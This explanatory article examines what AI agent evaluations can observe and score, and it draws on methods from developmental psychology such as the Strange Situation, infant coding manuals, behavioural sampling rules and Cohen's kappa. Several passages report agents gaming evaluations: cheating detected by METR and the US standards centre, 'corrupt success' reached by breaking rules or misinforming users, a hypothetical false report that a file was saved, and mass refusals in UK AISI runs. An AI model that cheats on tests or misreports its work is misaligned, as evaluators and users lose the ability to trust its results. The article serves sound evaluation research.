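# What evaluators can observe in AI evaluations, and how access shapes the behaviours they score

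## What does an evaluator see when an AI agent is tested?

An AI evaluation is a test in which an evaluator gives an AI system some input, collects the output, and scores it according to a rule. AI companies evaluate their models before releasing them. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also run evaluations, as do independent groups such as METR, which estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete. The scores influence decisions about release, funding and deployment.

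Most of the systems tested are large language models, which take in text and produce text. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) contrasts current practice with early evaluations, which treated these models as chatbots: the evaluator asked a question, the model answered, and the evaluator judged the answer. The evaluator of a chatbot can see all of its behaviour. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a file editor, and reacting to the results. One attempt can run to hundreds of messages, but many tests compare only the end result with an expected one. What an evaluator can detect therefore depends on which records the test software keeps and which of those reach the person or program that gives the score.

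### One run, from instruction to score

Suppose a company's sales workbook has two sheets. The Invoices sheet lists three March invoices for the northern region, for 21,400, 15,600 and 11,250. On the Summary sheet, a formula in cell C7 should add them up, but its range stops one row short, so the cell displays 37,000 instead of 48,250. To test an agent, an evaluator gives it the workbook and asks it to correct the March total for the northern region, change nothing else, and report back. The evaluator records 48,250 in advance as the gold answer.

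A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. In a clean run, the agent reads both sheets, extends the formula by a row, saves the file, and writes a closing message saying that C7 now holds 48,250 and that it changed no other cell. A small program opens the saved file, compares C7 with the gold answer, and records a pass.

The example is invented and very small. One real test of this kind, *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), gives agents 321 tasks built on authentic business data, including debugging tasks like this one. The tasks average 11.8 worksheets and 593.5 cell changes each.

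Even the small run produces many records. A UK AISI study of logs from its own cybersecurity tests describes the sequence of messages. A system message gives the agent its role and context, and a user message gives it the task. The model replies with an assistant message, which can contain written reasoning, a commentary, and a tool call, which is a request to run a tool with particular inputs. The tool's output comes back as the next message, and the loop repeats. When a model made no tool call, UK AISI's software inserted a user message telling it to continue, though no user was present. At each step, the software also gave the model the earlier messages but left out the model's earlier reasoning.

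| Record | What it holds in the spreadsheet run | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The request, the system message, the list of tools | Whether the agent kept to them |
| Messages | The agent's commentary and closing report | Whether the report is true |
| Reasoning trace | Text the model wrote before acting, such as a remark that the range stops a row short | Whether that text matches what drove the action |
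| Tool log | Every call to read or write cells, with inputs and returned outputs | Effects that no tool output mentions |
| Screenshots | A picture of the Summary sheet with 48,250 in C7 | Whether a formula or a typed number lies behind the figure |
| Final state | The saved workbook | How it came to be that way, including any change the agent made and then undid |
| Grader's input | The value of C7 and the gold answer | Everything else in the run |
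| Grader's verdict | Pass | The reasons, unless the grader writes them down |

Evaluators call the ordered record of messages a transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word for the complete record of an attempt, including reasoning and tool calls, but the transcript an evaluator receives may omit one or both. Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a booking agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked when the database contains no reservation.

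### The parts of the test

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent evaluation into a benchmark (the tasks and their solutions), at least one language model, a scaffold (the prompts, tools and feedback loops around the model) and an evaluation harness. The harness is the infrastructure that hosts the agent, tracks model calls and the environment, and handles grading. The grader can be code, another language model or a person. For the spreadsheet, code could compare C7 with the gold answer, a language model could judge the transcript against written criteria, or an accountant could inspect the file.

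Kirgis and colleagues sort the records into inputs, execution and outputs. Inputs are everything the agent has before it acts. They come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the company that serves the model, so it can be hard to work out what the agent was given. Execution is the loop of reasoning, tool calls and results. Outputs are the final submission and its grading. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, criteria and decision as well, because graders also make mistakes. An evaluator looking for signs of skill may need only the execution loop, but one who suspects a violation also needs the instructions. For example, whether a tool call that writes to cell C8 is harmless or a breach depends on whether the request included the words "change nothing else".

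"Harness" has two meanings in this literature. Anthropic distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs the test, from the agent harness or scaffold, which lets a model act as an agent. OpenAI's glossary uses "harness" alone in the second sense, for the prompts, tools, memory and control logic around the model. Both layers can affect scores. A scaffold with no tool for reading formulas makes the agent's task harder, while an evaluation harness that doesn't save formulas leaves the task unchanged but gives the evaluator less evidence.

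### From behaviour to score

Six things have to happen before a behaviour affects a score as it should.

1. The test gives the behaviour a chance to occur.
2. The agent produces it.
3. The software records it.
4. The record reaches the evaluator.
5. The evaluator, human or machine, recognises it.
6. The scoring rule counts it.

A break anywhere in this chain can make the agent's score too low if it hides a skill, or too high if it hides a fault.

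A test can measure a behaviour only if it gives the behaviour a chance to occur. If an agent's tool can write only to C7, the agent will always obey the instruction to "change nothing else", and its perfect score will reflect the tool. If someone forgets to include the Invoices sheet, the agent will fail a task that nobody could have solved. Kirgis and colleagues found similar faults in τ-bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles a simulated customer's requests under a written policy. By their count, 25 of the 50 tasks were defective: nine clashed with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. (Grading errors occur later, when the result is scored.) When they dropped these tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all of five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some rise was to be expected, since the search started from tasks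 that nearly every agent failed. But a team at Amazon had already flagged 20 of the 25 tasks when it checked the benchmark by hand, which supports the view that most of them were defective.

An agent may not attempt a task even when it has every opportunity to. UK AISI collected 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks that involved finding a hidden string by hacking. About 30% of one model's transcripts ran to some 800 messages, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were variants of a refusal, typically entered through the tool for submitting answers. A pass rate treats these runs as failures to solve the task. UK AISI concluded that it could not comment on whether the model was able to solve tasks it had not attempted. The spreadsheet agent might likewise decline to touch financial data, and its score of zero would then not measure its skill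 with formulas. Results also depend on chance, because the same agent behaves differently from run to run. An agent that damages a neighbouring cell in one run out of fifty has about an 82% chance of completing ten runs without doing so.

Recording failures are harder to notice. Suppose the agent types 48,250 over the formula instead of repairing it. The cell shows the right total, but the total will not update when someone corrects an invoice. If the harness exports the workbook as plain values and keeps no tool log, evaluators cannot tell the typed number from a working formula. Experts who inspected workbooks for *MBABench* (2026), a test of spreadsheet work in finance, found that agents working in Excel tended to enter fixed values where formulas belonged. The values were usually correct, but the workbooks were still professionally inadequate.

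A harness can also record everything but pass very little of it to the grader. Suppose the agent tries to save the file, fails, and reports success anyway. The tool log contains the error message and the workbook on disk still has 37,000 in C7, but the grader receives only the closing message and passes the run. Sometimes another organisation holds the missing record. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined whether models reasoned in writing about the rules they were breaking, but had to omit GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from this analysis because the institute lacked full access to their reasoning.

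Evaluators can miss faults they don't check for. A judge that checks only whether the total is right can easily overlook a stray edit in a workbook with a dozen sheets. *DUET* (2026) reproduces a grader prompt for spreadsheet tasks that addresses this problem. The prompt tells the grader to compare the output workbook with the input cell by cell, to treat damage to unrelated cells as a defect even when the requested change is correct, and never to score from the agent's own summary alone. Graders can also fail to recognise a correct answer. Anthropic reports that one benchmark's grading penalised the answer 96.12 because the expected value began 96.124991. To guard against undetected faults, UK AISI checked its automatic monitor for cheating against examples that its staff had identified by hand. It still presents its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

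The last link is the decision about how to score what was observed, and it can affect the result more than all the others. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same kind of scaffold. The trade magazine R&D World reports three estimates. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures. It was more than 270 hours when the attempts counted as successes, and 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, when they were left out. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. All three use the same runs and the same detected attempts, so they differ only because of the scoring rule.

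### Three kinds of claim

A score can support a claim about what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether the way it did something was acceptable. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) calls the first two by their usual names, capability and propensity. The spreadsheet run bears on all three claims, but the evidence for each is different.

One genuine success is strong evidence that an agent has a capability. A failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the agent may have refused the task, as happened in some of UK AISI's transcripts. A pass can also mislead. If the evaluator has left a file with the gold answer in the same folder and the agent copies 48,250 from it, the pass is no evidence that the agent can trace an error in a formula. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define cheating as a model exploiting a gap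 between what a task should measure and how it was implemented. In at least 4.8% of the logs from one of the center's cybersecurity tests, the agent succeeded this way by crashing the target server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. UK AISI's definition covers shortcuts that are out of scope or against the rules, so it concerns the agent's conduct as much as the validity of the measurement.

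A claim about propensity requires measuring how often a behaviour occurs over many runs, under conditions close to real use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that these conditions are hard to reproduce when an agent will deal with other organisations' agents, since simulated counterparts may not behave like the real ones. The less a deployer knows about the conditions of real use, the more its evaluation has to rely on measuring capability instead. OpenAI's playbook does not settle how outside evaluators should test propensity.

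The arithmetic differs too. In the standard model of test scores, the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the ability of the test-taker, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that tendencies do not work like this, because one can have too much of them. In their model θ is the strength of a tendency, and each task has a window from L to U within which that strength helps:

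P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ))

The first factor drops when the tendency is too weak and the second when it is too strong, while A scales the peak to 1. If U goes to infinity, the second factor disappears, leaving the ordinary capability curve. For example, an agent that is too reluctant to act without asking seeks confirmation of every step and never corrects C7, while one that is too ready to do so tidies up half the workbook. Both get a pass rate of zero, and only tasks with different windows can separate them. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and that tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone. However, their purpose-built test sets consisted of multiple-choice questions, which are quite different from an agent's work in a file.

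To judge whether an agent acted acceptably in a single run, an evaluator needs both the instructions and a record of the steps the agent took. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) use the term "corrupt success" for cases where an agent reaches the right end state by breaking rules or misinforming the user. They estimate that 27–78% of the successes τ-bench reported were corrupt. The exact figures deserve some caution because GPT-5 made most of the underlying judgements and was also one of the three agents tested.

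Anthropic seems to give the opposite advice. Its engineers found that checks for a fixed sequence of tool calls fail agents that find a valid route nobody anticipated, and they prefer to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took. In their example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better. Kirgis and colleagues respond to a stronger version of this view, that a success counts however the agent reached it. They note that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success by a dangerous route is a poor predictor. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Anthropic objects to prescribing steps, and evaluators can ban certain effects, such as changes to any cell except C7, without doing so. Anthropic also tells evaluators to read transcripts before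 they trust a score.

The typed-in total is harder to judge because the figure is right and the request did not mention formulas. One accountant would accept the correction and another would send it back. Anthropic's criterion for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The spreadsheet task does not yet meet that criterion, so the evaluator still has to decide, before running any agent, whether a typed number counts as a correction.

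## How do developmental psychologists set up an observation?

Researchers who study infants constantly face decisions like this one, because their subjects cannot explain what they were doing. A one-year-old who crawls to a closed door may be looking for his mother, or he may just be interested in the door. Adults who watch him readily supply their own explanation. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compares photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot that all appear to be smiling. The baby is probably happy, but the monkey's expression signals terror, and a program produces the robot's.

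Developmental psychologists decide before an observation what they will stage, what they will record, and what they will keep from the child and the adults in the room. They do this because observers who decide what a behaviour means only after seeing it can fit almost any explanation to it.

### The Strange Situation

The psychologist Mary Ainsworth published the first results of her Strange Situation in 1969. The procedure assesses attachment, which here means how a child uses a caregiver as a secure base to explore from and return to. *Standardization in Attachment Assessment* (Sroufe and Carlson, 2022) explains how to run it with children of 12 to 18 months. It takes place in a small room with toys on the floor, and its eight episodes involve the child, his mother (or another main caregiver) and a stranger. After a short introduction, each episode lasts three minutes unless the child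 becomes too upset. The mother leaves and returns twice during the procedure.

| Episode | In the room | What observers can see | What they could not tell from this episode alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mother and child, whom the examiner shows in | Very little, since this is only an introduction | Almost everything |
| 2 | Mother, child | How much the child explores, and how he keeps in touch with his mother | How he copes with a stranger or with her absence |
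| 3 | Mother, child, stranger | How he divides his attention between stranger, mother and toys | Whether his interest in the stranger depends on his mother being there |
| 4 | Stranger, child | Crying, searching or clinging after the mother leaves, and any drop in play | Whether he misses his mother or fears the stranger |
| 5 | Mother, child | How he greets her and whether he returns to the toys | How he would respond after a harder separation |
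| 6 | Child alone | Play, crying and searching with nobody to help | Whether any adult could comfort him |
| 7 | Stranger, child | Whether he accepts comfort or play from the stranger | Whether his mother would comfort him better |
| 8 | Mother, child | How he greets her the second time, and whether he settles | How he behaved before he was under stress |

If the child cries in episode 4, when he is left alone with the stranger, he may miss his mother or be afraid of the stranger. In episode 6 he is completely alone. If he still cries but calms down when the stranger returns in episode 7, he was probably upset about being alone. If he calms down only when his mother picks him up in episode 8, her absence is the better explanation.

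Ainsworth (1979) classified infants by their pattern of behaviour over the whole session, particularly in the reunions. Infants in Group B, usually called secure, use their mother as a base for exploring at first, explore less and often become distressed when she is away, and seek contact or interaction when she returns. Group A infants tend to avoid her at the reunion, while Group C infants seek contact and resist it at the same time. An observer who watched only episode 2 might see Group A and Group B infants playing equally contentedly, and one who watched only the separations might think a Group A infant, who often cries little, was the most secure.

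A child's play in a single episode does not show how much the child likes to explore. Ainsworth and Bell (1970), in *Attachment, Exploration, and Separation*, observed 56 infants who were nearly a year old. The infants explored less when their mother was away than when she was present, and they cried and searched for her more.

Much of the procedure protects what coders can observe in the reunions. The examiner may end a separation early, after a minute of continuous crying or 30 seconds of hard crying, but must never shorten a reunion, because whether coders classify a child as secure or insecure can depend on whether he settles within the three minutes of episode 8. The stranger slips out only after the greeting is over, so that she doesn't distract the child from it. Safer Society's *The Strangers Role* (2022) also has her step back from the child when a separation begins, so that he can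 notice that his mother has gone. The mother is told not to start any interaction in episode 2, but may respond to the child as she likes when she returns.

Ainsworth checked the laboratory behaviour against observations in the children's homes. Sroufe and Carlson argue that researchers can rely on her validation only if they run and score the procedure as she did. Those who modify it must say so and should not use her norms to interpret their results. The same caution applies to anyone who gives an agent more time or different tools on a published AI benchmark and then compares its score with earlier scores.

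### Where the camera goes

For the Strange Situation, Sroufe and Carlson recommend filming at the child's height, through a curtained opening in the wall. They advise against filming from the ceiling or through glass because both obscure the child.

Camera position matters even more in UC San Diego's *Guidelines for Coding the Object Examining Task*, because the coder has to time how long an infant looks at and inspects each object. The infant sits on a parent's lap at a small table and gets a different object every 20 seconds. The first four objects are from one category, such as toy animals, and the infant then gets the same four again. The ninth object is a new animal, and the tenth is from another category, such as a toy car. An infant who examines the car longer than the new animal has probably noticed the change of category.

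The camera must face the infant straight on and close up. If it points downwards, the film shows only the top of the head whenever the infant looks down at an object, and the manual warns that coding becomes "nearly impossible". The infant's behaviour hasn't changed, but coders can't measure how the infant examines the toys from the film. An evaluation harness has the same flaw if it saves the spreadsheet agent's workbook without its formulas.

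Objects and people can block the view too. A large toy may hide the infant's face from the camera, so experimenters choose toys that are small enough to handle but too big to swallow. They seat the infant snugly against the table so that toys don't disappear into the lap. Even when the eyes are visible, coders may not be able to tell inspection from a blank stare. Coders also need the soundtrack, where clicks mark the start and end of each trial. They listen for adults who name a toy or urge the infant to look at it, because this prompting disqualifies the data.

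### Which moments to record

Even with a perfect view, observers rarely record everything. Altmann (1974), in *Observational Study of Behavior*, complained that researchers often choose which moments to record without realising they are choosing. Her guide for observers of people and other animals starts from the question the data should answer. "Are males more aggressive than females?" could be about how often males start fights, how much of the day they spend fighting, or how much damage they do, and each of these needs different records.

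In ad libitum sampling, observers write down whatever they notice. The notes help them find ideas and catch rare events, but over-represent conspicuous behaviour. Altmann's own baboon data had a midday peak in social behaviour. She and her co-author suspected the peak arose because observers were more likely to take a lunch break when nothing interesting was happening. An AI evaluator who browses transcripts and notes anything odd is sampling ad libitum, which is useful for discovering new forms of cheating but gives poor estimates of how common they are.

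In focal sampling, which is more disciplined, the observer follows one individual for a set period and records every occurrence of the chosen behaviours, along with how long the individual was in view. Without that duration, an animal that spends half its time behind a bush would seem half as active as it is. In instantaneous sampling, the observer notes what an individual is doing at preset moments, such as every minute. This estimates the share of time spent on each activity, but not the number of separate acts.

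In one-zero sampling, also called partial-interval scoring, the observer divides the session into short intervals and marks whether the behaviour occurred at least once in each. Child researchers developed the method in the 1920s. In *Recording methods*, Bateson distinguishes sampling rules, which determine whom to watch and when, from recording rules, which determine how to write the behaviour down. Focal sampling is a sampling rule, while one-zero and instantaneous sampling are recording rules, so an observer can combine focal sampling with either.

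The choice of recording rule can greatly change a result. Suppose an observer watches a child for ten minutes, divided into 60 ten-second intervals, and in 30 of them the child glances at her mother once, for two seconds. Counting the intervals that contain a glance gives 50%, while timing the glances gives 10% (60 of 600 seconds).

| Recording rule | What the observer counts | Apparent share of time |
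|---|---|---|
| Continuous timing | 60 of 600 seconds | 10% |
| Partial-interval | 30 of 60 intervals contain a glance | 50% |
| Whole-interval | 0 of 60 intervals consist entirely of glancing | 0% |
| Instantaneous, at one random moment per interval | About 6 of 60 moments fall within a glance | About 10% |

The instantaneous estimate is right on average, though a single session could easily yield four hits or eight. Partial-interval scoring systematically overestimates the time spent looking, because it counts a two-second glance as if it filled the interval. Altmann points out that the share of scored intervals is only an upper limit on the share of time.

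This error can mislead observers who compare children, because its size varies. Suppose a second child looks at her mother twice, for 30 seconds each time, and each look starts when an interval does. She also spends 10% of the session looking, but her partial-interval score is 10%, not 50%. An observer who compared the two scores would conclude that the first child looked at her mother five times as much.

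Altmann also discusses a way to recover the number of acts from one-zero scores. If acts occur at random and at a constant rate, and n of N intervals contain none, the estimated rate is

λ = −ln(n/N) / t

where t is the length of an interval. For the first child, n/N is one half and t is ten seconds, which gives about 0.069 glances per second, or 42 in ten minutes. The true number is 30. The formula assumes that some intervals contain several glances, and here none does. Altmann's summary table gives the recommended uses of one-zero sampling as "None". Some primatologists objected, and in some data its scores do correlate very strongly with the share of time. But a strong correlation shows only that the scores put individuals in roughly the right order, and a figure of 50% can still stand for 10%.

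AI evaluators use one-zero scoring whenever they ask whether an agent cheated at any point in a run. The run is the interval, and a single lapse counts the same as cheating at every step. Longer runs also produce higher scores. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, it will break at least one rule in about 10% of ten-step runs and 63% of hundred-step runs. Evaluators who compare such rates between tests of different lengths may mistake the effect of length for a difference in the agent.

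### Ruling out other explanations

A complete and accurate record can still mislead if the observer has influenced the subject. Mitchell describes Clever Hans, a horse in Germany who seemed to do arithmetic and read clocks, tapping out his answers with his hoof. People suspected his trainer was giving him signals, but Hans could perform without the trainer. An official study in 1904 judged his abilities genuine.

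In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading small changes in the questioner's expression that told him when to stop tapping. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Pfungst had to create these conditions because arithmetic and face-reading would produce the same taps as long as Hans could see a questioner who knew the answer. Even Pfungst could not suppress the changes in his own face, so asking questioners to be careful would not have solved the problem.

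UC San Diego's instructions guard against such cues. The experimenter keeps the next toy out of sight and watches the infant only from the corner of one eye, since a direct look invites smiling and play. Parents must not name the toys or direct the infant's attention. An experimenter who chats with the parent during the first eight trials must keep chatting during the last two. Otherwise, the infant might examine the final toys longer because the room has gone quiet.

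Psychologists also test for rival explanations other than cues from adults. In a 2007 study that Mitchell describes, infants watched wooden shapes with googly eyes. A circle failed to climb a hill, then either a triangle pushed it up or a square pushed it down. Afterwards, almost all the infants reached for the triangle that had helped rather than the square that had hindered. The researchers also ran controls for simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement, and the infants showed no clear preference in those. They concluded that infants judge others by how they treat third parties.

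In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top, so only the helper's scene ended with a bounce. They repeated the experiment with the bounce at the top, at the bottom, or in both places. Infants tended to choose the character whose scene had the bounce, and they split evenly when both scenes had one. Kiley Hamlin, first author of the original study, replied in 2015 with new experiments suggesting that small differences in Scarf's scenes might have kept infants from seeing that the climber was trying to get up the hill. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories, with many more infants, found no significant preference for the helper.

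Mitchell calls this a strong negative result for the original hypothesis. It does not prove that bouncing explains the infants' choices in 2007, and a null result cannot rule out a weak preference. She is persuaded by the process, in which researchers spent 17 years looking for and testing alternative explanations. She finds this rare in AI evaluation.

### The case for borrowing these methods, and the case against

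The developmental psychologist Michael Frank (2023) argued on social media that many, perhaps most, tests of language models' cognitive abilities were deeply flawed. Outsiders could not reproduce the output of systems such as ChatGPT because they could not control the version or the random seed. He therefore proposed treating these models as "non-human subjects" and applying the rules of experimental psychology. His article *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023) suggests that developmental methods can complement computational ones for working out which representations a model uses. Mitchell adopts his comparison of children to an alien intelligence whose concepts scientists have to infer from experiments.

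Her own work shows that such experiments can reveal more than a score does. ConceptARC is a set of puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Mitchell's group gave it to people and to three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When they produced the right grid, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. A stated rule may not be the one that produced the grid, but Mitchell notes that the models' rules almost always matched their grids, including the wrong ones.

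Failures can be equally misleading. Jean Piaget found that infants under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Later researchers argued that infants know this much earlier, but forget the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to reach it. Psychologists distinguish between what a child knows (competence) and what the child does in a test (performance). Similarly, when Mitchell's group gave the models pictures instead of text, the models sometimes stated the right rule but could not apply it because they misjudged the size of the grid.

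In *Comparing Machines and Children*, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) turned twelve child experiments into text for LaMDA, an early Google language model. In a pilot, LaMDA cited the original papers, so they changed names, objects and colours. They also replaced "blicket", a nonsense word that researchers had invented so that no child would know it, with "zerpda", because "blicket" had become common in the literature. If LaMDA failed a control question, it scored zero, as a child would. On a scale from 0 to 5, it averaged 4.33 on social and moral tasks and 1.34 on causal reasoning.

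LaMDA's only perfect score came on a version of the helper and hinderer task. Infants had watched a puppet show and reached for a puppet, but LaMDA read a description and answered a question about its preference. It did not have to perceive the scene, because the writer of the description had already done so. The top score meant "equal proficiency to a child", but the 37 laboratories have since cast doubt on whether infants prefer the helper at all.

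The main objection to such borrowing is that tests designed for people rely on the assumption that the test-taker is human. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren’t people* contrasts machines that pass the bar exam with GPT-3's elaborate but mechanically nonsensical attempts to move gumballs from one bowl to another. We would expect a person who passed the bar exam to be able to move the gumballs. *Running cognitive evaluations* (2023) asks whether a model that passes a human test has the ability being tested. It treats this as a question of method and leaves aside whether machines can have mental capacities at all.

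Mitchell shares the objection and lists anthropomorphic assumptions among the common faults of AI tests. On ConceptARC, for example, the models did best when they received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. The choice of digits was arbitrary, yet Google's Gemini based one of its rules on their numerical values. People looking at colours could not have made this mistake, so a designer who tested the puzzle only on people would never have found it.

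The objection is much stronger against borrowed tests than against borrowed controls. The Object Examining Task depends on infants losing interest in familiar things, and there is no reason to expect that of a language model. Pfungst's controls required only two explanations that predicted different taps, not any assumption about how horses think. Altmann's rules need some adapting, since she wrote them for observers who could not write everything down. An evaluation harness can log every tool call, but somebody still has to decide which of several thousand transcripts to read.

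## How does a coding manual turn behaviour into scores?

Whoever reads those transcripts also has to decide what counts as an instance of the behaviour. Suppose the spreadsheet agent corrects C7 and also widens a column so that the new total fits. One evaluator records a breach of "change nothing else", while another thinks column widths don't matter. Both have read the transcript correctly, but they lack a coding manual (or codebook), a document that defines each behaviour and gives rules and examples for doubtful cases. The people who apply the manual are called coders, and the labels they assign are called codes.

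### What a manual contains

A manual starts with the unit of analysis, the stretch of behaviour that gets one code, such as a message, a tool call or a whole run. An operational definition then describes the behaviour by what a coder can find in the record, such as "the agent did not reopen the file after saving it" rather than "the agent was careless". Inclusion and exclusion rules address predictable disputes, and borderline examples show how to apply them. Coders also need a code for cases where the record doesn't contain enough to decide. The table compares UC San Diego's manual for the Object Examining Task with one that an evaluator might write for the spreadsheet agent.

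| Part | Examining an object | Making an unrequested edit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One 20-second trial with one toy | One run |
| Operational definition | Seconds in which the infant inspects the toy with focused attention | The agent writes to any cell except C7, or changes the format of any cell |
| Inclusion and exclusion | Engaged inspection counts. A glazed stare does not | Column widths count. Cells that recalculate because C7 changed do not |
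| Borderline example | The infant holds the toy out to a parent and may be looking at it: do not count | The agent overwrites C8 by mistake and restores it: count |
| Cannot be determined | No separate code, though a toy that hides the face can make coding impossible | The harness kept no tool log, and the saved file shows no other change |

Under another of UC San Diego's rules, if an infant "mouths, sucks, bangs, or throws the object, it is not counted as looking time". UC San Diego acknowledges that an infant who sucks a toy is learning something about it, but the task cannot assess what infants learn by mouth. A toy that the infant holds out is excluded because two coders can rarely agree on whether the infant is looking at the toy or at the person behind it. Both rules make the scores more consistent but leave out some real attention, so an infant who keeps offering his toys to his mother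 will seem less interested in them than he is.

Without a code for "cannot be determined", coders tend to write "no", and missing evidence then looks like good behaviour. Suppose only 60 of 100 runs have a tool log, and coders find unrequested edits in 6 of those 60. If they code the other 40 as "no", the reported rate is 6%. If they leave those 40 out, it is 10%, which is right only if the runs without logs resemble the rest. Without that assumption, the true rate across all 100 runs could be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

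*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) includes such a code in one of its example scanners, which are automatic methods for finding patterns in logs. The scanner checks for signs that a model knows it is being tested, and returns "yes", "no" or "unsure". The paper also recommends a separate "other" category for behaviour that is plainly visible but fits none of the existing codes, which helps researchers find gaps in the manual.

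### Training coders and checking their work

UC San Diego used to train coders by having them code each infant five times, looking for one aspect of behaviour each time, such as sucking or the quality of looking. After several years' experience, the laboratory replaced this with a shorter course. A lab assistant and the new coder watch recordings together, in slow motion where necessary. The new coder then codes five practice infants, chosen to range from easy to extremely difficult. The assistant stays nearby for the first two, and the new coder must reach at least 90% reliability against the original coders on these before coding the other three alone. The same threshold applies to those three.

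A trained coder codes each infant twice. The coder goes through all ten trials, takes a break, and starts again, because coding the same trial twice in a row can introduce bias. The coder's two timings of each trial must be within a second of each other. A second coder does the same, and the two coders' average timings must also agree to within a second.

Even this check can miss a disagreement that reverses the result. Suppose one coder times the infant's examination of the new animal at 6.2 seconds and the toy car at 6.6, while the other gets 6.7 and 6.3. The coders' timings for each toy are within a second of each other, but they disagree about which toy the infant examined longer, which is what the task measures. UC San Diego therefore requires full agreement on which examination was longer. If the coders differ, they both recode the trials until they agree and note how they resolved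 the dispute.

Settling disagreements like this is called adjudication. It gives researchers a single score to analyse, but two coders who have discussed a case no longer provide independent evidence that the rule is clear. Researchers should therefore calculate reliability from the codes each coder assigned before the discussion.

Coders who start out reliable may gradually change how they apply the same rules, which is called observer drift. *I Code or AI Code* (Fong, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which fatigue made classroom observers' scores more variable and less precise over time, and notes that large projects need to recalibrate their raters continually. High agreement doesn't rule out drift, because two coders who regularly discuss their cases may drift together. A better check is to mix recordings from the start of the project into the coders' later work and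 compare the new codes with the old ones.

The coders should not know which recordings will be coded twice. Someone who knows that a colleague will recode Tuesday's work may take more care on Tuesday, and the agreement figure will then overstate how reliable the coding was during the rest of the week. Language models don't tire, but the coding can still shift when a company replaces the model, so Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to revalidate the whole set-up whenever they change it.

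### When 90% agreement is poor

The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of units that two coders code the same way. It can be very misleading when a behaviour is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 transcripts and judge whether each contains an unrequested edit.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 88 | 93 |
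| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

Coder A and a second coder agree on 90% of the transcripts, but a third coder who answered "no" every time, without reading any of them, would agree with coder A on 93%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both coders handed out their codes at random, each keeping to their own overall rates. Kappa is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance predicts. In the example, each coder says "yes" to 7% of transcripts and "no" to 93%, so

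pₑ = (0.07 × 0.07) + (0.93 × 0.93) = 0.8698

κ = (0.90 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698) ≈ 0.23

The coder who always answers "no" gets a kappa of 0. If the behaviour were common, and the coders both said "yes" to 45 transcripts, both said "no" to 45, and again disagreed on 10, with each alone saying "yes" to 5, they would still agree on 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

Coders who are good at their job can still get a low kappa when the behaviour is rare. Suppose each coder catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other transcripts, and their mistakes are independent. If half of the transcripts contain the behaviour, the coders will agree on about 86% of them, with a kappa of 0.72. If only 2% contain it, agreement rises to 90% but kappa falls to 0.23, almost exactly the result in the table. The low kappa is still a useful warning, because at 2% prevalence about 73% of the transcripts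 each coder flags are false alarms.

Because kappa depends heavily on how common the behaviour is, researchers should publish the full table of codes alongside it. Readers can then see, for instance, that of the 12 transcripts flagged by at least one coder, only 2 were flagged by both.

### Codebooks for agents

In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) set out to write a general codebook for agent behaviour. They started with categories from an existing theory of language agents and expanded them using 565 sentences from 20 research papers that describe agents' behaviour. A language model suggested a code for each sentence, and six of the researchers divided up the suggestions and accepted, renamed, replaced or discarded them. The final version has 10 broad actions, such as planning and reasoning, divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. Rules separate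 similar codes. For example, "executing" covers only carrying out an action, so the deliberation beforehand gets another code. For coding actual runs, the researchers also keep a library of ambiguous quotations with the labels people settled on.

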